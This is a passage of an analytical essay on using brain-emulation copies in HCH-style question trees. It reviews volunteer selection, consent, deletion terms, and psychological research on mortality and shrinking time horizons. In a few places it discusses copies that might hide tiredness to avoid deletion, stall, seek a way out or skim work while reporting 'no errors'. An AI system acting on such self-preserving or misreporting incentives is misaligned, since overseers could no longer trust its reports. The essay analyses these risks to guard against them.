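A copy's reasons for accepting deletion matter if its job is to give its judgement, though in many other jobs they make no difference to the results. Shulman describes several kinds of people who might accept deletion. One shares Parfit's view of survival. Another is a soldier who would die for her country, even a hundred million times, if other copies could take up her commitments. A third is a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results and would give way to any emulation that could do more good. Caplan would add the man who does as he is told. All four might work diligently, but they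 would probably disagree about how much danger a government may expose its citizens to.

Shulman unintentionally gives a good example of the problem. Two powers each have weapons that would destroy the other in a first strike, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own population. People who care about their own lives would see that as a disaster, but a superorganism could soon replace the dead and would see their loss as no worse than an ordinary day's deletions. If a designer filled a tree with people chosen for that attitude, their advice on nuclear strategy would be alarming.

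Even a weak link between indifference to one's own end and other values could matter. Suppose that willingness to be a spur and concern about other people's deaths both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of only −0.2. People in the top thousandth for willingness average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean. Their concern for others would then average 0.2 × 3.37, or about 0.67, standard deviations below the mean, and three-quarters of the population would care more than the typical person chosen. The correlation could just as easily be positive, since the soldier accepts her death because she cares about other people. A designer would have to measure the correlation among the candidates.

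Docility has a more direct drawback. In HCH, a copy sometimes has to report that it made no progress or that the question makes no sense, and someone chosen because he never complains may not do either.

It therefore seems safer to look for judgement first and then for someone on the shortlist who can bear being a copy, though this makes the search longer. If one person in a hundred has good enough judgement, and judgement is unrelated to willingness, only one in 100,000 has both, and a 95% chance of finding one would require screening about 300,000 people. The willingness may not last, either. Hanson suspected that an upload with a million copies would try hard to differ from them, including in its values, just as identical twins raised together differ more than twins raised apart. A copy that runs for a year would have much more time to do that than one that runs for an hour.

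### Copying at a good moment

The timing of the scan matters because the same person can be patient after a good night's sleep and useless after a bad one. The Slate Star Codex review of Hanson's book gives the example of a surgeon who performs five operations a day and doesn't need to remember yesterday's. Her employer saves her state after one full night's sleep. When the working copy begins to tire, it finishes its current operation. The employer then deletes it and starts another from the saved state, so the surgeon never needs to sleep again.

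The review's second example uses a holiday in the same way. A company keeps one em, the "trunk", on permanent holiday. Every morning it makes a thousand copies of the trunk, works them for twenty-four hours and deletes them. At any moment 1,000 of its 1,001 ems are working, but each of them remembers a life of nothing but holidays. The review supposes that such a pleasant existence would put the copies in the mood for a full day's work.

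Those memories might have the opposite effect. A copy made on the hundredth morning remembers waking up on holiday on all 99 earlier mornings, because only the trunk's memories carry over to the next day. A thousand copies woke up to work on each of those mornings, but none of them is left to remember it. By Elga's rule, someone waking up has a 1 in 1,001 chance of being the trunk. But the copy remembers being the trunk every time, so it would expect to be the trunk again and be shocked to find itself at a desk.

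Rest alone, then, does not prepare anyone for the news that he is a copy. It may be better to copy him after he has heard it. Shulman suggests saving an emulation again once it has learned what a long job requires, so that later copies start with that knowledge. Operators could do the same with acceptance. They would tell one copy what it is and give it company and as many weeks as it needed to adjust. If it accepted its situation, they would save that state and start all later copies from it. Each would then have had the time to adjust that a dying patient often has.

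That first copy might suffer a good deal, and it would no longer be quite the person the designer chose. If the operators tried this several times and kept the calmest result, they would be making a second selection, among Hugh's possible states of mind. A copy that has given up may look much like one that has accepted its situation, and giving up would probably affect its answers.

A saved state also goes out of date. The short story "Lena" (2021), by qntm, takes the form of an encyclopedia entry about the first runnable scan of a human brain. Most scans wake up in terror, but this one, of a man called Miguel Acevedo, wakes up cheerful and eager to help, so it becomes the standard worker. Decades later, users still get its best work by telling it that the year is 2033, when brain emulation was new and exciting. Acevedo himself comes to want every copy deleted. His good mood on the day of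 the scan depended on what he believed about his future, so users have to keep lying to the copies to preserve it.

The review also suggests getting a rested worker without deletion by speeding up an em a thousandfold for its holiday. A week away would then take ten minutes of office time, and the same em could return to work.

### Consent and the copy's change of mind

The original signs an agreement for work that the copy will do. Hanson's contracts rely on the copy remembering that it agreed, but how much that memory helps depends on what the volunteer thought he was agreeing to.

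A man who thinks of his copy as somebody else may consent to almost anything for a small fee, since he won't live through the hour himself. His copy will also think of them as two different people, and may not feel bound by what he agreed to. A man who expects to be the copy will bargain harder. He may insist on short runs, a pleasant room and a way out, and his copy will remember winning those terms for itself. The volunteer who accepts the smallest fee may therefore be the most likely to produce a copy that withdraws.

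Consent can lapse even when the volunteer cares about his copies. Shulman considers a person, A, who is about to become B and C and cares only about her own future selves. She cares equally about both, so she would like them to care equally about each other. Once they exist, though, B may care only about B. Shulman expects people in A's position to use training to change how their successors feel, which suggests he doesn't think an agreement would be enough.

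Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) depicts this failure of consent. In it, 15% of copies made from old or dying people decide that they can't face living as copies, and all of those made from young, healthy people do. Paul Durham has copied himself four times for his own research, and each copy has ended itself within fifteen minutes of waking. The fifth wakes up and wants to do the same. It realises that Durham prepared by thinking about the man who would stay outside, so he never took in what would happen to the copy. When it tries to leave, it finds that Durham has removed the exit. According to SuperSummary's *Permutation City*, it then demands to be treated as a collaborator, and Durham agrees.

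Egan invented these figures, and his copies end their lives to escape an indefinite existence inside a computer, whereas a short-lived copy faces nearly the reverse. But a real volunteer could easily make Durham's mistake. A designer could guard against it by having the volunteer plan the copy's hour in detail and asking a trial copy, once awake, whether it still agrees. Later copies would start from the same saved state, so the trial copy's answer should predict theirs better than the original's signature does.

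### Deletion and its alternatives

A copy that expects deletion has nothing to gain or lose afterwards, so nobody can pay it, and threatening to kill it has little effect when it will soon be deleted anyway. Its incentives also depend on what triggers the deletion. The surgeon's copies end when they tire, so a copy that wants to live has a reason to hide its tiredness and begin another operation. If deletion comes when the task is finished, the copy has a reason to work slowly. Deleting the copy at a fixed time avoids both problems, although a copy that doesn't want to end may still spend its time looking for a way out.

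Storage means saving the copy's final state without running it. The copy can hope to resume one day, and it knows that someone could restart it and question it about its work, which should encourage honesty. Hanson expects the law to use archived copies to help establish what an em knew and intended. But a copy that nobody restarts experiences no more than a deleted one, so the value of storage to the copy depends on how reliable the promise to restart it is. Some copies might prefer deletion because they fear that a thief would restart them and torture them into working.

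Retirement at a slow speed gives the copy a future of its own, which an employer can improve or withhold. In Slate Star Codex's example, running an em at normal speed costs $100 a year. Running it at a thousandth of that speed costs ten cents a year, which $10 invested at 1% would cover indefinitely. The em would then take about twenty years to live through a week. That $10 is far more than the cost of a day's labour from a copy, which is 27 cents at the same prices. The labour in cousin_it's tree would cost about $300 million, and retiring all its copies would take a fund of $11 billion.

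Higher returns or slower running would reduce that bill. At a millionth of normal speed, the fund would need only a cent for each copy, but a week of the copy's experience would take about 19,000 years, and Hanson doubts that em civilisation would stay stable enough for slow retirees to live long. The copies could also pool their savings and let one chosen at random retire on the total. This might satisfy a copy who regards the winner as himself, but any other copy in a pool of a thousand would have a 0.1% chance of retiring, however well he worked.

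A designer could combine any of these endings with a right to stop. Hanson expects ems usually to have a right to suicide, but permission to end early is worth little to a copy with forty minutes left. Permission to stop working and spend that time as it likes would be worth more. Instead of a careless answer, an unwilling copy could then return a blank, which the copy above would easily recognise. The right would also rule out Caplan's threats, which he defends only for workers who can't quit. But copies from one saved state will tend to decide alike, so a distressing question might get no answers at all.

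Better terms also make more people suitable. If one person in a thousand can accept deletion after an hour, perhaps one in fifty could accept storage with a right to stop. The second figure is a guess, but if it is right, finding someone who also has one-in-a-hundred judgement would mean searching about 15,000 candidates instead of 300,000. A designer who cares about the quality of the answers may do better to spend money on improving the terms than on finding someone who would accept worse ones.

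## How people react to the thought of their own death

Even if good terms persuade Hugh to volunteer, his copy will spend its hour knowing that it will end. If the copy panics, it will probably give the copy above it a visibly poor answer, or none. Social psychologists have mostly studied a reaction that is harder to spot. In their experiments, people think about their own death for a few minutes, report feeling no worse, and then judge other people more harshly.

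### Terror management theory

Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed terror management theory in 1986, drawing on the anthropologist Ernest Becker. Becker argued that people are intelligent enough to know that they will die, and that this knowledge could overwhelm them. In the theory, culture protects them by supplying a worldview, a shared picture of how the world works and how a person ought to live. It offers those who live up to it a kind of immortality, either literal, such as an afterlife, or symbolic, such as the hope that their work or country will outlast them. To feel protected, people have to believe in the worldview and have enough self-esteem to think they meet its standards.

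Such faith is fragile, because other people reject the worldview and seem to manage well without it. If the theory is right, people who have just thought about death need the faith more than usual. The theory therefore predicts that they will be kinder to those who uphold their values and harsher to those who break or question them. Psychologists call this worldview defence.

*Evidence For Terror Management Theory* (Rosenblatt, Greenberg and colleagues, 1989) reports the theory's first experimental test, in which 22 municipal judges set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Half the judges had just answered two written questions about what would happen to them as they died and what emotions the thought of their death aroused. Those judges set an average bail of $455, compared with $50 for the others.

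A second experiment compared students who disapproved of prostitution most with those who disapproved least. Among the disapproving students, the questions about death raised the average bail from $78 to $414. Among the tolerant ones, the average rose from $118 to $146, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a third experiment, students who had thought about death recommended a larger reward for a woman who had helped the police catch a violent mugger.

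Later researchers turned this into a standard procedure. Some participants answer the same two questions about death, while a control group writes about dental pain or watching television. Everyone then spends a few minutes on something unrelated. Theorists usually add this delay because they think people push thoughts of death away at first, so the effects appear only once people have stopped thinking about it. Participants might then read one essay praising their country and another criticising it, and rate the writers. The measure of worldview defence is how strongly they prefer the writer who praised it.

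If a copy of Hugh is asked how the city should treat people who sleep in its parks, and he already thinks they are a nuisance, the theory predicts that he will recommend something harsher than the original Hugh would. It also predicts that he will be more suspicious when asked whether a foreign government's offer is sincere, and that he will find it harder to give a fair account of a political party he has always voted against. The students' results suggest that the direction of the error would depend on what Hugh already believed. His copies share those beliefs, so a vote among them would not cancel the error out.

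Asking the copy how it felt would not help either. The judges filled in a mood questionnaire just after the questions about death, and they reported no more anxiety, hostility or depression than the control group.

The theory could also support a more hopeful prediction. A copy whose original lives on, with the same values and unfinished projects, has a better kind of symbolic immortality than most people can expect, so it might have less need to defend its worldview. But according to the theory, people also need to see themselves as valuable members of something, and that may be hard for a copy that has just learned it is one of a billion.

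### Whether the effect is real

For about twenty years, the evidence looked very strong. Burke, Martens and Faucher (2010) pooled 277 experiments and found an average correlation of about 0.35 between the reminder of death and the attitudes or behaviour it was supposed to change, which is large for social psychology. It means that about 70% of the time, a randomly chosen person who had been reminded of death would show the predicted reaction more strongly than a randomly chosen person who had not. If the reminder had no effect, the figure would be 50%.

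But many of the experiments were small, and journals are more likely to publish positive results. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues (2022) repeated a well-known 1994 experiment by Greenberg's group with American students and the two kinds of essay. Twenty-one laboratories collected data from about 2,200 people, and the main analysis included about 1,550 of them. Some laboratories followed a protocol that several of the original researchers had helped to write, while others designed their own version from the published description. Neither group of laboratories found the effect. Overall, people who had thought about death differed from the others by 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17.

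In a summary for the Center for Open Science, Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff acknowledged that the timing was a problem. The laboratories collected data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's election, and at least one of the original researchers had told them that he or she would not run the study then. American students may well have felt differently than usual that winter about an essay praising America.

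The main dispute was over which laboratories' data to include. Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski (2020) pointed out that the project's published plan called for at least 40 people in each condition at each laboratory, and that several laboratories had fallen short. When they included only the laboratories that met this minimum, they found a significant effect in the predicted direction. Pyszczynski is one of the theory's founders, but the objection was reasonable, since plans are published to stop researchers from choosing their rules after seeing the data.

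Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues reanalysed the data under both sides' rules in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*. They used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Under the critics' rules, only 225 to 699 people remained, and the results ranged from about 2 to 1 against an effect to about 1.3 to 1 in favour of one, which is too close to tell. With 2,211 people, the data favoured no effect by about 10 to 1. Across all 45 distinct combinations of the suggested rules, the data favoured no effect in 43 and favoured an effect by less than 2 to 1 in the other two. The critics may have been right about the plan, but following it more strictly leaves too few people to establish the finding.

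Other attempts have had similar results. *Defending one’s worldviews under mortality salience* reports three studies in which the researchers first checked that their essays supported or opposed the views of students at a German university. The largest had 1,356 participants. The combined difference across the three studies was 0.09 standard deviations, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, also failed to reproduce the basic effects, including the effect on ratings of an essay attacking the participants' country.

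The largest review of the published work is more favourable to the theory. In *Managing the terror of publication bias*, Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) gathered between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the analysis, and applied several methods of correcting for unpublished failures, which gave conflicting results. They concluded that some of the studies reflect real effects, but that most were too small to detect the effects they tested for and many individual findings may be spurious. They advised anyone planning a replication to assume a correlation of 0.18, about half the 2010 figure, and to follow expert guidance strictly.

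The table converts these results to a common scale. The last column shows the total number of people an experiment needs, split evenly between the two groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

| Source of the estimate | Difference in standard deviations | Chance that a reminded person shows more of the effect | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burke and colleagues' average | 0.75 | 70% | about 60 |
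| Planning figure from Chen and colleagues | 0.37 | 60% | about 230 |
| *Defending one’s worldviews under mortality salience* | 0.09 | 53% | about 3,900 |
| Klein and colleagues | 0.07 | 52% | about 6,400 |

The planning figure is well outside the range that Klein and colleagues' data allow, so even if it is right for some experiments, it is probably wrong for the one with patriotic essays. *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a post on Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychological research, suggested that the review might be the "nail in the coffin" for the theory.

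A 2026 post on the same blog, *Why Most Meta-Analyses (in Psychology) Could Be False*, raised another problem. Chen and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new study could lie anywhere from −1.05 to 1.77. If true effects follow a bell curve across that range, about three in ten are negative, meaning that thinking about death makes people less defensive of their worldview. Some of those reversals would be large, but no published study reports one. Either researchers have hidden many striking results, or true effects don't follow a bell curve.

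As of late 2026, there is little reason to expect a short writing exercise about death to change most people's political judgements by much. It may in some settings, but nobody has reliably identified which. Some researchers have suggested that thoughts of death make people follow whatever social norm they have in mind at the time. If so, a designer could make use of this by beginning every question with a reminder to be fair. Schindler, Hildard and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evidence for this idea in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* and concluded that it needs testing in large, preregistered experiments.

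A small average effect is a little less reassuring for a tree of copies than for a jury. The table gives the shift relative to the differences between people, and copies of one person differ from one another much less. If they differed by a tenth as much, a shift of 0.07 standard deviations between people would be 0.7 standard deviations between copies. On a question that would otherwise divide the copies evenly, 76% of them would then give the same answer, and a majority vote would make the bias look like a clear verdict. This would only affect questions on which Hugh was already undecided, but people tend to consult a large tree of copies about such questions.

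### A reminder is much weaker than a date

Although there are many of these experiments, they are also limited as evidence about copies. A student who writes about dying expects to carry on with his day afterwards. His death is probably sixty years away, and the writing brings it no nearer, whereas the copy's end is certain and set for a particular time.

*Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual exercise had little effect. At 22 laboratories in 11 countries, 3,447 students wrote about either death or dental pain. Some of them then completed 25 word fragments, six of which could become words related to death, such as "COFF _ _" ("coffin" or "coffee") and "SK _ _ L" ("skull" or "skill"). Those who had written about death produced an average of only 0.17 more death-related words than those who had written about dental pain, or about one extra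 word for every six students.

Rife and colleagues did not test worldview defence. They suggested that their result and the failed replications might both be right, because the exercise does bring death to mind, but perhaps too faintly to change anyone's opinions. The control group may also have been thinking about death more than usual, since the laboratories collected the data during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

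If so, a stronger reminder of death might still produce the effects that the theory predicts, and a copy would have an extremely strong one. The failed replications can't rule this out. But the theory does not clearly predict worldview defence in someone who keeps thinking about how little time he has left, because it says that the defence begins after death has left his attention. It might begin only when the copy became absorbed in the question, which is when the designer wants a fair answer.

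Rife and colleagues' results make that timing doubtful too. Thoughts of death came to mind most easily straight after the writing exercise, and less easily after students had read a short article about a renovated hotel. The theory's account of the delay implies the opposite. This is mildly encouraging for a copy, since it suggests that an interesting problem might take its mind off death, at least until it next checks how much time it has left.

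### What people write when they are about to die

People who are facing death are better evidence of how a real end affects someone. *Dying is Unexpectedly Positive* (Goranson, 2018), work that also appeared in *Psychological Science*, first compared blog posts by dying people with posts by healthy people who imagined dying. The 597 real posts came from the last three months of 25 people who died of cancer or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. Goranson asked 45 healthy people to write a post as if they had terminal cancer and a few months to live.

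The healthy people expected dying to be worse than the patients' posts suggested. Negative emotional words made up 2.25% of the imagined posts and 1.70% of the real ones, while the share of positive words was about the same. Positive words became more common in the patients' posts as death approached, while negative words did not clearly increase.

Goranson also collected the last statements of prisoners whom Texas executed between 1982 and 2013. She compared them with statements by 117 people who imagined that they would be executed the next day, and with 188 poems by death-row prisoners, most of whom were further from execution.

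| Writing | Negative emotional words | Positive emotional words |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners' last statements | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Death-row poems | 5.1% | 10.3% |
| Imagined last statements | 7.0% | 6.4% |

The prisoners wrote and spoke more about religion and other people than did those who wrote the imagined statements, which accounted for part of the difference in positive words. People who imagine dying may picture only the event and forget that they would have someone to talk to about it, or that they would find a way to make sense of it.

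Counting words is a crude method, though. The software treats "I am not happy" as positive because it contains "happy". Trained assistants who read the statements rated the real ones as more positive than the imagined ones but found no difference in how negative they were. Goranson also asked 151 people which statements came from prisoners and which from volunteers, and they could not tell. The averages may differ, but individual real and imagined statements apparently do not look very different.

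The people in both samples had also selected themselves. Patients were included only if they had written at least ten posts over at least three months. Someone who stopped writing because he was in despair would be missing, or would have contributed only his better weeks. Of the 500 executed prisoners, 104 made no statement, and we don't know what they felt. Those who did speak had an audience, and a man saying goodbye to his mother will probably choose gentle words however frightened he is. A blogger with worried followers may do the same.

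So these texts are better evidence of how people near death can behave than of how they feel. That is still useful to a designer, because a prisoner who can write a kind and coherent message minutes before his execution has not lost control of himself. But he had one thing to say and had probably thought about it for years, so his message is weak evidence that he could have done demanding, unfamiliar work such as proving a lemma.

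### Depression and the wish to die

Clinicians who interview dying patients find a good deal of distress that could easily be missing from a collection of blogs. Mitchell and colleagues (2011) pooled 24 studies of about 4,000 patients in palliative care, which relieves the symptoms of serious illness. About one in six met the psychiatric criteria for depression, and about one in ten had an anxiety disorder.

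The psychiatrist Harvey Chochinov and his colleagues asked 200 terminally ill patients whether they wanted to die. They reported in 1995 that 44.5% had at least occasionally wished death would come soon, and 8.5% had a serious and persistent desire for it. Depression was by far the factor most strongly linked to that persistent desire, affecting 59% of the patients who had it and 8% of the others. The desire was also more common among patients who were in pain or lacked family support.

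Most people worry that a copy would be terrified of ending, and wanting to die is almost the opposite reaction. A patient may want to die because death would end an illness, but a healthy copy wouldn't have that reason. It would have no pain either, since the designer controls what its body feels. It may well be depressed by its situation, though, and a depressed copy that didn't mind ending could be as useless as a terrified one, because it might see no reason to finish the work.

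These percentages also have different consequences when copies of one person fill every position. In a hospice where one in six patients is depressed, most patients are coping at any given time. If the same odds applied to Hugh, there would be a one-in-six chance that nearly all his copies would become depressed. A few trial copies might reveal the problem.

A trial could mislead if the copy's feelings changed quickly. In a later study from 1999, Chochinov's group asked 168 dying cancer patients to rate their will to live twice a day. The average patient's largest change within twelve hours was about a third of the scale. Anxiety, depression and breathlessness all affected the patients' will to live. A patient who feels hopeless in the morning may therefore feel quite different by evening, but a copy that wakes up hopeless and runs for only an hour may stop before its mood changes.

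### The nearest case to a healthy copy

Of these groups, the prisoners are most like a copy with an hour to run. Most are healthy, and they know the time of their death, which other people have set. The patients' date of death is uncertain, and their symptoms affect how they think and feel. The students in the laboratory have no expected date of death.

Like the healthy volunteers whom Goranson asked to imagine an execution, the copy has had no time to get used to the idea of dying, so it will presumably dread the prospect at first. Prisoners on death row have usually had years to get used to it, and patients who blog have often had a year or more. Goranson's results suggest that people can become calmer, but they don't show how quickly, and the blogs and poems cover months or years.

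The copy also lacks most of what seemed to help. It has no visitors, and in HCH its only reader is another copy who wants an answer to a question. If it is religious, its religion probably has no settled teaching about what happens to one of several copies of a living person. The original's survival may be some comfort, but the Tibetan monastics' answers suggest that a comfort considered only in theory may not be reliable.

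This matters most for deciding how soon after hearing the news a copy should start work. If each hour-long copy in a tree like cousin_it's spent its first twenty minutes adjusting, the designer would need about 40 billion copies instead of 27 billion for the same labour, and twenty minutes might not be enough. Starting them all from the saved state of a copy that had already adjusted would take less computation. Even then, it would be sensible to give them mathematics before questions about foreigners, criminals or political opponents, because people can check a frightened copy's proof line by line but can't do the same for its verdict on the people sleeping in the park.

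## How goals change when little time is left

A copy can be calm about its end and still not want to do the work. Hugh enjoys mathematics partly because he gets better at it, and a copy with an hour left will have no later proofs where it can use what it learns. Laura Carstensen, a Stanford psychologist, has a theory of how people's goals change as their time runs out. It suggests that Hugh's interest might fade while someone else is relying on it.

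Carstensen's socioemotional selectivity theory divides people's social motives into two kinds, acquiring knowledge and regulating emotion. According to *Taking time seriously* (1999), people put knowledge first when they see the future as open-ended. They meet strangers and try new things because what they learn may be useful later. When they see their time as limited, they put managing their emotions first and would rather be with people they already love.

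Carstensen developed the theory to explain why older people tend to report better emotional well-being than the young, despite worse health and smaller social circles. But the theory is about how much time people think they have left, and age matters only because older people usually expect to have less. A healthy 35-year-old man who learned that he had little time left should start to want much the same things as a 75-year-old.

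### Separating time from age

In 1990, Barbara Fredrickson and Carstensen asked people to choose one of three companions: a member of their immediate family, a recent acquaintance they seemed to have a lot in common with, or the author of a book they had read. According to the website Brewminate, 65% of young people chose the acquaintance or the author, while 65% of older people chose family. When the young people imagined they were moving across the country in a few weeks, 80% chose family.

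In *Influence of time on social preferences*, Fung, Carstensen and Lutz (1999) found that the change also works in reverse. Older people in the United States and Hong Kong normally preferred familiar company, but this preference disappeared when they imagined having much longer to live.

The same researchers studied Hong Kong's return to China in 1997 as a real example of an ending. A year before the handover, only older people preferred familiar company. Two months before it, younger people did too, but a year afterwards they no longer did. The handover did not shorten anyone's life, so it seems the end of a familiar way of living can be enough to produce this preference. However, many families were emigrating at the time, and people may simply have wanted to see relatives who were about to leave.

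*Influence of HIV Status and Age on Cognitive Representations of Others* (Carstensen and Fredrickson, 1998) held age roughly constant by comparing three groups of young gay men: those without HIV, those with HIV but no symptoms, and those with symptoms. The men sorted cards describing possible companions by how similar they seemed. The closer a man was to the end of his life, the more his sorting depended on how he would feel about each person. But the men with symptoms were also ill, and illness may make kindness matter more to people regardless of how long they expect to live.

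### A preference for good news

The theory also implies that people with little time will pay more attention to pleasant things, because this helps them feel better now. Compared with younger people, older people notice and remember positive material more than negative, which psychologists call the positivity effect. Reed, Chan and Mikels (2014), in *Meta-Analysis of the Age-Related Positivity Effect*, pooled 100 studies with 7,129 participants in total. Older people favoured positive material by 0.13 standard deviations and younger people favoured negative material by 0.12, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

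Such a preference would be a serious fault in someone checking a proof, who has to notice its errors. But the effect depended heavily on instructions. The difference was 0.48 standard deviations when people could look at the material however they liked, for example as if they were watching television. It was only 0.13 when the researchers restricted them, such as by asking them to rate the material or warning them of a memory test. Reed and colleagues also describe a 2007 experiment by Löckenhoff and Carstensen in which telling people to concentrate on gathering information removed the effect from their decisions. A copy clearly told to look for errors might therefore show little of it.

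### What the pandemic showed

The COVID-19 pandemic made people of all ages think about death at the same time. Jiang and Carstensen (2023), in *COVID-19 reduced age differences in social motivation*, asked four samples of Americans which of the three companions they would choose for half an hour of online chat. Two surveys took place during the first wave and two after vaccines became available. The table shows the percentage who chose a family member.

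| Survey | Aged 18–35 | Aged 36–59 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 66% | 71% | 77% |
| May 2020 | 65% | 67% | 72% |
| March 2021 | 58% | 71% | 73% |
| June 2021 | 51% | 63% | 71% |

The pandemic probably narrowed the age difference without removing it, and even the narrowing could be partly luck. The differences between age groups were statistically significant in both 2021 surveys but in neither of the 2020 ones. When the two 2020 surveys are combined, the oldest group was still about 8 percentage points more likely than the youngest to choose family, a gap that would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. In 2021 the gap was about 18 points. Jiang and Carstensen's conclusion that young people's preferences during the first wave were indistinguishable from those of older people is therefore slightly too strong.

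The share of young people choosing family fell from about 65% in 2020 to 54% in 2021. But each survey questioned different people, and the researchers did not recruit them all in the same way. The question also specified a relative "you have not recently seen", which in April 2020 would have reminded many young people of parents they could not visit, so they may have chosen family just because they missed their parents. A copy might choose family either because it has little time left or because it misses people it can't visit.

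### Evidence against the theory

The most recent experiments did not support the theory. They reused a writing exercise from Barber et al. (2016), in which people plan as if they had six more months of good health or as if they would live to 120. In the 2016 study, young adults who imagined the six-month limit went on to remember relatively more pleasant pictures and fewer unpleasant ones. Mara Mather, who worked on that study, and Kennedy tried the exercise again in three experiments with 236, 431 and 259 students, reported in *About time?* (Kennedy and Mather, 2026).

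In each experiment, the students watched pictures flash past at ten a second and tried to spot the one that was on its side. They were more likely to get it wrong when a striking picture appeared shortly before it. Pleasant pictures did not distract the students more after they had imagined having six months left, though they should have if having little time draws people towards pleasant things. The third experiment added a memory test much like the 2016 one, and overall the exercise made no difference to that either. Students who imagined the short future before the long one remembered fewer pleasant pictures than unpleasant ones, the opposite of the earlier result.

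The exercise may have been too weak. In the first two experiments, students who had imagined having six months left rated their real futures as no less open than other students did. A copy's deadline would be real. In the third experiment, Kennedy and Mather told students to keep thinking about the time they had left while they worked, which is closer to what a copy would do. They suggest that this may have drawn the students' attention to unpleasant things, because the idea of dying soon is unpleasant.

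A short horizon doesn't seem to make people happier, either. *Limited time horizons lead to the positivity effect in attention* (2024) reports that a short horizon shifted attention towards positive material but did not produce more positive emotions. In Kennedy and Mather's first two experiments, the students' mood fell by two or three points out of 100 after they imagined having six months left, and rose by about four after they imagined living to 120. Chu and Carstensen (2022), in *Revisiting the Role of Perceived Time Horizons in Socioemotional Selectivity Theory*, acknowledge that several studies found no link between a limited horizon and better well-being or a more positive outlook, and that some linked it to worse well-being.

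"Little time left" can mean different things. *Hour Glass Half Full or Half Empty?*, a study of 3,933 American adults, found that people's answers about the future fit two factors better than one: how many opportunities they expect and how limited their time feels. A retired woman may feel that time is short and still have a good deal to look forward to, but a copy in a closed room has very little time and very little to look forward to.

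Studies do not always find these age differences. *Characterizing Age Related Positivity Effects* (2018) combined all the data from one laboratory's studies of which emotional situations people choose to enter, and found no overall difference between younger and older adults. Mooney and Best (2026), in *Time, Age, and Well-Being*, found that feeling connected to one's future self helps explain why older people report greater well-being, beyond what their time horizons explain, but a copy won't have a future self to feel connected to.

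Evidence from workplaces is more relevant to whether a copy would do its job. *Future Time Perspective in the Work Context*, a review of quantitative studies, found that people who see a long future at work are more interested in learning and growth. The results were less consistent for generativity, the wish to do something for those who come after. *The influence of age on emotion-regulatory strategies*, another review, found only partial and indirect support for the theory at work, because most studies inferred changes in goals from workers' ages instead of measuring them.

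There is fairly good evidence that people with little time left prefer familiar company, though it comes mostly from answers to hypothetical questions. There is weaker evidence that they notice more good things because their time is short, and nobody has shown that they do worse work.

### An hour with a long proof

Suppose a copy of Hugh gets a proof with forty steps and has an hour to find any mistakes. Checking a step properly takes a minute and a half, so the hour is just long enough. He can't talk to anyone he knows.

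Step 12 uses an inequality that Hugh's copy has never seen. At his desk, Hugh would stop and learn it, partly because he might need it again. The copy won't, so he assumes it is correct and moves on. By step 20 he is thinking about his sister. He can't call her, so he starts a letter in the margin, in case someone passes it on. The letter takes fifteen minutes, and he ends up checking thirty steps properly and skimming the last ten.

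If Hugh spots 90% of errors when he checks a step and 20% when he skims it, and an error is equally likely anywhere, then his chance of missing it rises from 10% to

0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 80% = 27.5%.

These figures are invented, and they leave out whatever he missed in step 12. In both cases the copy above him would read the same sentence, "I found no errors." Giving the proof to more copies would help less than one might expect, because they would all tend to skim the ending. A designer could start each copy at a different step and ask it to list the steps it had checked.

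The copy might also want to know what the proof is for. Older people usually look up less information before making a decision, but Shavit and Carstensen (2020), in *Age Associated With Preference for More and Emotionally Meaningful Information*, expected choices about how to spend time to be an exception. In their study of 262 people aged 18 to 93, older participants wanted more information about the activities they could choose, especially about the emotional benefits. If Hugh's copy reacts to a short future as they did, it could be a bad idea to begin its hour with an unexplained question.

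Some people would be happy to spend their last hour on a proof. Even in the spring of 2020, about a quarter of people over 60 chose the acquaintance or the author over their family. A designer needs only one suitable person to copy, and an older volunteer may be easier to judge. A retired mathematician who still checks strangers' proofs for pleasure already knows that her time is limited, so her work today probably predicts her copies' work better than a 25-year-old's work would predict his copies' work.

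None of these studies involved a person with an hour left. The real endings were months or years away, and participants still had friends and family they could usually phone when they wanted familiar company. The copy can't call anyone, and the studies don't show whether people in that position settle down to work or keep thinking about the person they want to call. How quickly goals change is also unclear. People answer differently within minutes of imagining a move, but a copy might keep Hugh's working habits for an hour before its new priorities had much effect.

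### A better reason or a longer run

One way to keep the copy interested is to present the task as worth doing for its own sake. Fung and Fung (2024), in *Emotionally Meaningful Goals in Late Adulthood*, reviewed what researchers have counted as an emotionally meaningful goal. The term most often meant preferring positive experiences to negative ones, but it also included closeness to other people. A designer could tell the copy who needs the answer and why, and promise to deliver a short letter at the end.

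The explanation has to be true, or the copy may see through it. It should also make finding a mistake feel like a success. If the copy learns that a sick child's treatment depends on the theorem, he may start hoping the proof is right. It would be safer to tell him that engineers are about to rely on the proof and someone could get hurt if he missed an error.

A copy could instead run for longer, but the run would have to be very long to make the future feel open. Six months counted as a short future in the writing exercise, so a run of a day or a week is well within the range where the theory predicts that goals will change. Slow retirement wouldn't help much, because so little of the copy's own time would pass.

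A longer run solves the problem of step 12. Spending twenty minutes learning an inequality is a poor use of a one-hour life, but it makes sense for a copy that will check similar proofs all week. That copy would have a practical reason to learn, even if it had lost interest in learning for its own sake. If Hugh is checking a single proof in a field he knows well, honestly explaining who needs the answer takes almost no effort and is worth trying first. If he has to learn the field before he can check anything, he needs enough time to use what he learns, however important he believes the work is.

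## Cooperation and effort in a last round

A copy of Hugh who feels calm about the evening and finds his proof interesting may still notice that he can get away with careless work, because he will be gone by the time anyone finds a mistake in step 34. Economists have studied this temptation since the 1950s, mostly through a game called the prisoner's dilemma. The simplest version of their theory predicts that self-interested players will never cooperate if they know when the game will end. Real people do cooperate, although many cooperate less as the end approaches.

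### The prisoner's dilemma and backward induction

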